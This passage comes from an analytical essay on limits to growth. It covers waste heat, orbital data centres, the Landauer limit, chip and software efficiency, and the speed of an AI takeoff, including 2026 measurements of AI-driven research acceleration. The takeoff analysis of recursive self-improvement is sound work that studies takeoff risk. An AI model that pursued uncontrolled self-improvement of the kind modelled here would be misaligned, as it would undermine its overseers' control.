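Freitas rejects giant sunscreens because he thinks they would devastate photosynthesis or the climate. This is a weak objection to blocking 2% of sunlight, but it gets stronger as the economy grows, because offsetting 100 watts of waste heat per square metre would require blocking about 42%. Freitas also calculates that removing every greenhouse gas from the air would raise his limit by a factor of 10 to 20 at most, or about four doublings. He concludes that the only lasting way round the limit is to move into space.

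### Moving industry into space

Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre in orbit has to shed all its heat as radiation. Suppose it uses one gigawatt and has flat radiators at 300 K (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9. Each side gives off about 410 watts per square metre, so radiators that work on both sides need an area of 1.2 square kilometres. If the equipment can run hot enough to keep them at 350 K, they need only 0.65 square kilometres. Sunlight or heat from the Earth falling on the radiators would increase both areas. Zhu and Zhu say, without giving a calculation, that cooling gigawatts of computing in orbit would take several square kilometres of radiators, which is about right.

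The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. At 25% efficiency, they would have to cover 2.9 square kilometres to supply the gigawatt. Cooling therefore makes an orbital data centre heavier and more expensive, but doesn't rule it out.

Zhu and Zhu also point out that the rockets would heat the Earth. Suppose it takes 500 MJ of fuel to launch each kilogram, and the data centre weighs 20 kg for each kilowatt it uses. The launch then releases as much heat as the same computers would release on the ground in about four months. Like energy payback time, this limits how fast computing in orbit can usefully grow. If it doubled more often than about every 80 days, the launches would heat the Earth more than running the computers on the ground would.

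In early 2026, companies including SpaceX and Lonestar Data Holdings already had plans for computing in space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Its stated motives included moving towards a civilisation that uses the Sun's entire output.

Only an enormous number of such data centres would affect the planet's heat budget. An economy that had reached a ceiling of 2,000 TW on Earth would need another 2,000 TW in space for its next doubling, or two million one-gigawatt data centres with 2.4 million square kilometres of radiators. Hein and Rudelle calculate that at 1% growth a year, the space economy would have to overtake the Earth's within 70 years of the Earth reaching its limit. At one doubling a year, it would have to match the Earth's economy in one year and be seven times as large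 after three, so it would need to be large already when the Earth reached its limit.

Computing is one of the easier things to move off Earth, because its results can return as radio signals. Shulman suggests moving industries that use a lot of energy to produce information and don't need to be near people. Heating homes and transporting people would still release heat on Earth.

Industry in space could grow far larger than on Earth. The Sun gives off about 2×10¹³ times as much power as humans use, enough for 44 doublings of today's energy use. To grow beyond that, an economy would need the energy of other stars, and Nachtrieb and Smith show that the speed of light would then limit its growth rate. If stars are evenly spread, the radius of an economy growing at a rate r must grow at a rate of r/3. Its edge would have to move at the speed of light, c, once the radius reached 3c/r. That radius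 is 20 light years at 15% growth a year. At one doubling a year, it is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star, so an economy that had used up the Sun's output could not keep doubling every year.

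## How much room physics leaves for better computing

An economy at its heat ceiling could still do far more computing if chips became more efficient. A current AI chip gives off about 25 million times as much heat per operation as the minimum physics allows for erasing one bit. That ratio overstates how much hardware can improve, because an operation erases more than one bit. It also leaves out software improvements, which can achieve more with the same number of operations.

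### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the least heat released by erasing one bit of information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961.

Picture a memory that consists of a single gas molecule in a box. The molecule sits in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. Erasing the memory means resetting it to 0, whatever it held before. One way is to push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps bouncing off the piston, so pushing takes work. If the piston moves slowly and the temperature stays at T, halving the space takes

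W = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The molecule ends up with no more energy than it had at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) gives the value at 300 K, roughly room temperature, as 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5×10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. Any device that erases a bit, however well designed, must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T.

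Arithmetic on a chip also loses information. If a circuit multiplies two numbers and keeps only the answer, 12, the inputs could have been 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, point out that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a minimum heat of about 2.9×10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

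Ordinary circuits lose more than that because they discard information at every step. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses about 1.2 bits on average when its inputs are random. A simple multiplier for 4-bit numbers has 16 of these gates, so it loses about 19 bits before adding their outputs.

### A chip and a brain

NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site as holding 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and networking. Each chip can do up to 3.5×10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and at that rate each operation uses about 7×10⁻¹⁴ joules. An operation on more precise 16-bit numbers uses about nine times as much energy.

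The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody can count its operations directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. The table divides 20 watts by each of these figures to give the energy per operation.

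| What | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| 8-bit operation that erases 10 bits | 2.9×10⁻²⁰ | 10 |
| Brain, if it takes 10¹⁷ operations a second to match | 2×10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ | 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Rubin chip, 4-bit | 7×10⁻¹⁴ | 25 million |
| Rubin chip, 16-bit | 6×10⁻¹³ | 220 million |
| Brain, at 10¹³ | 2×10⁻¹² | 700 million |

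At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is 3 to 4 times as efficient as the chip working with 4-bit numbers. Across his full range, it could be anywhere from 360 times better to 28 times worse, so it isn't clear that the brain is still ahead. In the online discussion of *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, the essay's author estimated that a brain-sized AI would draw about a kilowatt on the chips of the time, and thought AI was held back by limited knowledge of algorithms. At its peak 4-bit rate, a Rubin site would need only about 70 watts for 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real programs run below the peak rate, often because data doesn't reach the chip fast enough.

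Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit to estimate a maximum for the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7×10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each operation erases several bits, the brain can't be doing much more than 10²¹ operations a second, and Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain requires more than that at under 10%. He did not consider the method conclusive, partly because a physical system can use very little energy and still take an enormous number of operations to simulate.

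### Thermal noise and wires

A chip that erased bits at the Landauer limit would be useless, because heat would keep flipping its bits. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and the chance that a random thermal kick pushes the state over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, that chance is one half.

NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If every transistor could fail once per cycle, there would be about 5×10²⁷ chances of an error each year. Limiting expected errors to one a year would require an energy barrier of 64 kT, about 90 times the Landauer limit.

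That rough figure lies within the range used by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They put the minimum energy for one reliable switch in CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They also estimated how many transistors have to switch for each 4-bit operation. A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in a typical cycle, so the minimum is around 30. Circuits that control the multiplier and move data could raise that number to 3,000.

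Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. Each time a wire charges and discharges, it turns

E = CV²

into heat, where V is the voltage and C the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the wire holds per volt. Capacitance rises with length, and the capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. That leaves shorter wires and lower voltages. Ho and colleagues considered wires of 12.5 to 190 nanometres per transistor and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

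The best end of that range can't be reached. If every value were as favourable as the estimate allows, charging a wire would take 2.5×10⁻²¹ joules, slightly less than the Landauer limit. Thermal noise on the wire would be about 0.13 volts, larger than the 0.1-volt signal. This makes little difference to the central estimate, which depends on the middle of the range.

They drew random values from all the ranges and added the energy for switches and wires. The central result was 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules each, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They calculated that this was about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The Rubin site figures leave room for improvement by a factor of about 180 for 16-bit operations and 340 for 4-bit ones, but those figures include cooling and networking, so the chips themselves are closer to the limit.

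A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. The efficiency of these chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so at that pace the gain would take about 21 years.

The efficiency limit also sets a minimum cost for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. At 200 times the efficiency, the electricity for the same work would cost $15. Even if chips were free, computing could therefore become only about 2,200 times cheaper, unless electricity also became cheaper.

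The estimate covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory apart from processing and throw away the energy of each switch. Other designs might do better. Davidson and colleagues think that chips could improve about a millionfold before reaching the Landauer limit, compared with a few hundredfold for conventional ones. The extra factor of several thousand would require a new kind of hardware that works reliably near the limit, and the limit's existence is not evidence that anyone can build it.

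### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. As *Dissipative Learning* notes, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure. It keeps every intermediate result until it has the answer, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. Running it backwards returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its starting state without erasing it. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory for the intermediate results.

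Running backwards avoids the Landauer limit, but the circuit must also recover the energy stored in its wires and transistors. A conventional chip connects a wire to the full voltage at once, and the rush of current turns energy into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the heat is only about

E = CV² × (RC/t),

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC, the wire's natural charging time. Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the heat per operation to a tenth, much as slower movement cuts the drag on Freitas's robot arms.

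Running chips more slowly to save energy requires more hardware. A chip that runs ten times slower does a tenth as many operations a second and gives off a tenth as much heat per operation, so it produces a hundredth of the heat. The same heat budget can then support 100 times as many chips, which together do ten times as much computing. This could suit a mature economy at its heat ceiling. An economy that was still doubling every year would have more use for fast chips, because it would run short of chips before it ran short of ways to shed heat.

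Slowing operations down also stops saving energy at some point, because transistors leak current constantly and a slower operation leaks for longer. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate, partly because engineers would have to redesign the devices substantially to handle signal timing. Reversible designs still matter in theory because the Landauer limit is a strict minimum for erasing bits but not for computing.

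Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can change from one distinct state to another. Using this kind of reasoning, Hans Bremermann in 1962 and Seth Lloyd in 2000 calculated maximum speeds of 10⁵⁰ operations a second or somewhat more for a kilogram of matter. Lloyd's hypothetical computer would store about 10³¹ bits in a litre, but it would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at a billion degrees.

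### How far software could improve

Better software can do the same job with far less computation. To sort a million numbers, a program that compares every number with every other makes 500 billion comparisons. A good program needs about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer, and it runs on the same chip. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs can be sure of finishing with fewer than about 18.5 million. This limit is mathematical rather than physical, and nobody has found a similar one for learning or reasoning in general.

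Estimates of how much more efficient computing could become start from the brain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. They guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning.

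The estimate then adds 4 to 12 factors of ten for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, often learn from poor material and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. This brings the total to 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

| Source of improvement | Factors of ten left, by Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Conventional chips | 2 |
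| All chips that erase bits | 6 |
| Software | 13 |
| Making more chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 |

The software figure is the largest and has the weakest support. The first five factors of ten depend on Carlsmith's central estimate, and his plausible range alone would allow anything from three to seven. The rest is mostly opinion. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), one of its authors said they had set their limits by asking various people how software might improve beyond the level of the brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then having others review the answers. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their model. A wider range makes both an early plateau and a much larger explosion more likely.

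The measured rate of software improvement doesn't show where that improvement will stop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and perhaps sixfold a year for recent models. Ten years at the threefold rate is a gain of nearly 60,000 times, so several factors of ten are clearly possible. If software could still improve by 13 factors of ten, it would take 17 to 27 years to do so at these rates.

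The last row of the table needs a correction for heat, because it is based on the economy capturing 3,000 times as much energy as today, which would warm the Earth far too much. With energy use at 100 times today's level and the same rise in AI's share of electricity, chip production could still grow by a factor of roughly 10,000.

### Ceilings on intelligence

Several recent papers go further and try to derive limits on intelligence itself from the Landauer limit. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system's intelligence, I, by its performance on a list of tasks. He assumes that the score can be at most α times the number of irreversible operations the system performs. Each such operation costs at least kT ln 2, so a system that runs for a time τ on power P must satisfy

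P/I ≥ kT ln 2 / (ατ).

The proof is valid, but the floor depends on α, the amount of intelligence each operation yields, and Perrier sets no maximum for α. The better sorting program gets the same score with 25,000 times fewer operations, so its α is 25,000 times as high and its floor is 25,000 times lower. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the link between intelligence and irreversible operations holds.

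His second theorem is supposed to tighten the limit by using the complexity of the system's change of state, but it doesn't follow from the proof. In the proof, intelligence and minimum power are both proportional to the same measure of complexity, so dividing one by the other cancels that measure and leaves only the first theorem.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a system that keeps reusing its memory can learn at most one bit about its environment for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases. The limit depends on reuse because wiping the memory takes energy. A reversible circuit can copy any number of bits into blank memory with as little heat as one likes, if the energy needed to supply that memory isn't counted.

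This limit on learning is real but extremely loose. The 40,000 chips in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site have 12 petabytes of memory in total. Under the limit, filling all of it with new knowledge must release at least 0.0003 joules, which the site uses in about three trillionths of a second. Takahashi and Hayashi describe the limit as a yardstick far beyond current hardware. They also say that knowing more about an environment doesn't guarantee success in it.

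Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, claim that representing a bit always takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, and use this to work out when a system should store an answer rather than recompute it. The energy-free copying that Takahashi and Hayashi describe is a counterexample. Xu and Li's derivation also mixes units, because it starts from a minimum for energy multiplied by time and then replaces it with kT ln 2, which is an energy. They write that language models are rapidly approaching the physical limits, but the chips that run them are still millions of times above the Landauer limit.

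*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues from the Landauer limit that each step in an agent's reasoning has a maximum complexity. Even if that is right, a limit on each step doesn't limit what an agent can achieve over a long chain of steps.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models when self-improving AI could reach infinite ability in a finite time. This happens in the model if ability, I, grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ, with p greater than 1. With a equal to 1 per year, p equal to 2 and a starting ability of 1, it takes at most a year. A fixed power supply limits how many bits the system can erase each second. If every unit of improvement needs some minimum number of erasures, this also limits the rate of improvement, and ability cannot become infinite in a finite time. But that minimum is another assumption about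 how well software can use its operations, and even if it holds, it does not rule out a millionfold improvement.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to fundamental physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits allow. These papers have the same weakness. A computer with finite power and memory must have some limit on its ability, but working out that limit from a cap on erasures also requires a limit on how much ability each operation can yield.

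Present hardware already shows how loose the cap is. At peak rates, NVIDIA's site does 1.4×10²¹ 4-bit operations a second, enough for 1.4 million brains at Carlsmith's central estimate. Memory could run short much sooner than processing speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store, and the site's chips hold 12,000, enough for one such brain. The Landauer limit and the limits of conventional chips restrict how many operations a joule can power. How much a system can do with those operations depends on its software and data, for which physics gives no comparable figure.

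## What limits the speed of an AI takeoff

The efficiency of chips limits how many operations an AI system can perform, but not how quickly better AI leads to still better AI. That speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and on how long each round of improvement takes. Most mathematical models of AI takeoff include only how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The feedback equation

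The usual starting point is

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k and r are constants. Each time ability doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2ʳ, so the next doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | First ten doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
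| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years | Steady addition |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

When r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that ability passes every finite level before a certain date. Nobody expects ability to become infinite, but growth might follow such a curve for long enough to matter before something stops it.

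Because ability has no agreed unit, economists often let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. In the version that Ord sets out, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Those researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them raise progress by a factor of 2^λ, with λ no greater than 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which cuts percentage progress by a factor of 2^β for each doubling of efficiency. Together these give

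r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. An intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

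### Why the length of the loop matters

In the equation, every improvement takes effect at once. In reality, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles AI's ability and the first takes three months. If every later round also takes three months, ability reaches 16 times its starting level after one year and 256 times after two. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the first four end after 3, 4.5, 5.25 and about 5.6 months. The tenth takes about four hours, and infinitely many rounds fit into six months.

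The size of the gain in each round hardly matters to this result. If each round added only one unit of ability, the loop whose rounds keep halving in length would still pass every finite level within six months. The loop whose rounds always take three months would never reach infinity, even if each round squared the AI's ability. Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up without limit. Times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their sum has no limit.

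Real generation times can't shrink to nothing, so Ord concludes that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest. The proof is sound but not very reassuring. If ability starts at 2 and is squared every three months, it reaches 65,536 after one year and about 10⁷⁷ after two. Or suppose each loop doubles ability, and the time per loop starts at three months, halves until it would be less than a week, and then stays at one week. Ability then doubles 31 times in the first year, a two-billion-fold increase. Ord also notes that progress at ten times the human pace would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further, because it would bring a decade of advances every year.

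The practical limit on takeoff speed is how quickly AI developers can produce each new generation of systems. If each generation multiplies ability by a fixed factor, the shortest generation time sets the shortest doubling time.

### Training runs, chip plants and power stations

AI can improve through several loops at once, and some loops take far longer than others. In the table, the figures for scaffolds (the programs around a model that give it tools and memory), training and printing technology come from Ord. The other rows use the chip-industry figures and Binder's estimates for an automated economy.

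| What improves | Time for one round | Part of a software explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold around a model | Seconds | Yes |
| The model, through a new training run | Months | Yes |
| Chips made in existing plants | Months | No |
| The number of chip plants | 2–4 years | No |
| Electricity supply, for its first doubling | 2.4–6.7 years | No |
| The technology for printing chips | Decades | No |

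A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, avoids the four slowest loops. AI might design a better chip in a day, but the design wouldn't help until a plant had made the chips.

Better software doesn't remove the need to train new models. It can shorten a training run, but a lab can use each gain in efficiency only once. If software becomes eight times as efficient, a lab can train a model of the same quality in 11 days instead of three months, which shortens each round of improvement. Or it can keep the three-month run and get a model that would previously have taken eight times as much computing, which makes each round more valuable but no shorter.

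Scaffolds can change in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same.

Checking the results takes time too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement works best where something outside the model can check the answer, such as a proof checker or software tests. Without such a check, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The survey also found that people still choose most research directions. AI may therefore improve very quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work that takes months to judge.

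### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If AI could do the work of a thousand times as many researchers but the supply of computing stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much for experiments. AI research uses a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10%.

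The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labs can make up for scarce experiments with more thought, and adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. If σ is below 1, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. In the standard formula, with equal weight on researchers and computing, that maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting pace.

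| σ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each lab's mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If staff and computing are good substitutes, labs should switch heavily to whichever becomes cheaper. The labs did switch heavily to computing, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

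The result reverses if research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that staff could not replace it. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

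The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments never changes, but the estimate is supposed to capture how that number relates to staff numbers. The later estimate for OpenAI implies nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training, though the two figures may divide research from training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not harm the estimate if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

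Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to five or six times its present pace. Davidson replied that such estimates are a poor guide to a thousandfold change because they come from factories where the number of workers per machine varied only about twofold. He added that they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best.

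Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers, rather than staying fixed as the objection assumes.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter for software progress. Davidson replies that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing.

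This is good evidence against a strict limit from frontier-size experiments, but it comes from a decade in which computing grew every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that better training methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of these methods may help only when training runs keep growing, so progress could fade on a fixed stock of chips. Labs may also have looked mainly for methods that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones. If so, they might find other methods once computing stopped growing.

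*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates how much the computing constraint matters when σ is exactly 1. By their figures, software efficiency has recently grown about as fast as researchers and computing combined, which puts the return to research, λ/β, just below the threshold of 1. Computing has two thirds of the weight in that combination, so if only the number of researchers grows, the return falls to about 0.3, too low to sustain an explosion. The return would recover somewhat if experiments came to need less computing, as Davidson suggests. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing such assumptions directly, for instance by assigning research teams random computing budgets.

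Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, despite the computing constraint. He defined one as a 100,000-fold gain in less than a year without new hardware. At the past decade's rate of threefold improvement a year, that gain would take ten and a half years. In the table, a thousandfold increase in researchers gives roughly the necessary speed at a σ of 0.83, but no number of researchers would be enough at 0.71. The data can't yet distinguish between those two values, and the requirement would be even higher if ideas get harder to find.

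Computing is only one possible bottleneck. In a podcast from Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argued that researchers can divide up only part of the work. A factory can improve its assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many engineers it hires. He added that AI might loosen this limit, because one larger mind needs less coordination than many small ones.

Tasks that only people can do are another constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains, which provide more AI labour, separately from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks left to people. It leaves out the limit on experiments, so it can't show which constraint would take effect first.

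### Chips and electricity

AI progress today comes from both hardware and software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient. The product of these factors, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in "effective computing", which means it doubles every 3.6 months. If the stock of chips stopped growing but software kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to 7.6 months, cutting the growth rate roughly in half. The growth rate would fall further if software progress depends on ever larger training runs.

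AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If chips keep doubling in energy efficiency every 2.7 years, the electricity they need grows about 2.6-fold a year. Starting from Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024 within about four and a half years. If AI's actual share was a tenth of that estimate, it would take two and a half years longer. Total data-centre power use has recently grown by about 15% a year, and because AI chips are part of that total, their power use can't grow faster than it for long.

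Electricity and chip supply are likely to slow the growth of AI computing within a few years unless both industries expand much faster than they do now. New chip plants take years to open, and data centres face local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

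These delays would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion once it had begun. If it lasted a year, it would end before a chip plant begun on the first day could open. The chips already in use would matter much more, because they would determine how many AI researchers and experiments could run.

### The pace in late 2026

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

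Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

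METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

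Anthropic was more cautious in its public August risk report, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

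METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But the world's AI computing capacity was more than tripling every year while METR made its measurements. Growth that fast can easily hide a bottleneck that would slow research if the stock of chips were fixed.

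In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop could sustain itself without more computing or staff if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

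Measurements of feedback strength are of limited use for predicting an explosion. Ord shows that the strength of feedback over one range of ability can't establish whether growth will reach an asymptote, because the feedback could strengthen or weaken later. How far generation times can fall matters at least as much, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report theirs.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, another leading AI company, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing and organisational investment.

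In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than full automation. Both statements could be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help is just enough to keep progress steady. The interview includes no measurements, so the October figures are better evidence about pace.

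### Slowing a takeoff or capping it

Ord finds it plausible that the growth rate will climb until the loop is about as short as it can get, and that growth will then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until ability nears a ceiling.

Training time, the supply of experiments and the difficulty of dividing up research limit the speed of the steady phase. They would slow a takeoff, but none of them determines how capable AI would be when it ended. The time it takes to build chip plants and power stations slows today's progress in a similar way, since much of that progress comes from adding computing power.

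The efficiency limits of chips and software mainly determine where a takeoff ends. Ord lists several other limits that a takeoff might reach sooner, including gaps in the training data and the limits of neural networks. A takeoff could also stall because the AI that started it had some weakness it could not correct, so two takeoffs might end at quite different levels of ability. The stock of chips affects both the speed of a takeoff and the AI's final ability, because it determines how many experiments labs can run and how much computing power the finished software can use.

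The midpoint of the estimate by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill is that software could still become 10¹³ times as efficient. Reaching that limit would take 27 years at the past rate of improvement, 14 years at twice that rate and 2.7 years at ten times that rate. If the limit were a thousand times lower, reaching it at the fastest of these rates would take only about seven and a half months less.

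## What a growth limit says about warning time and harm

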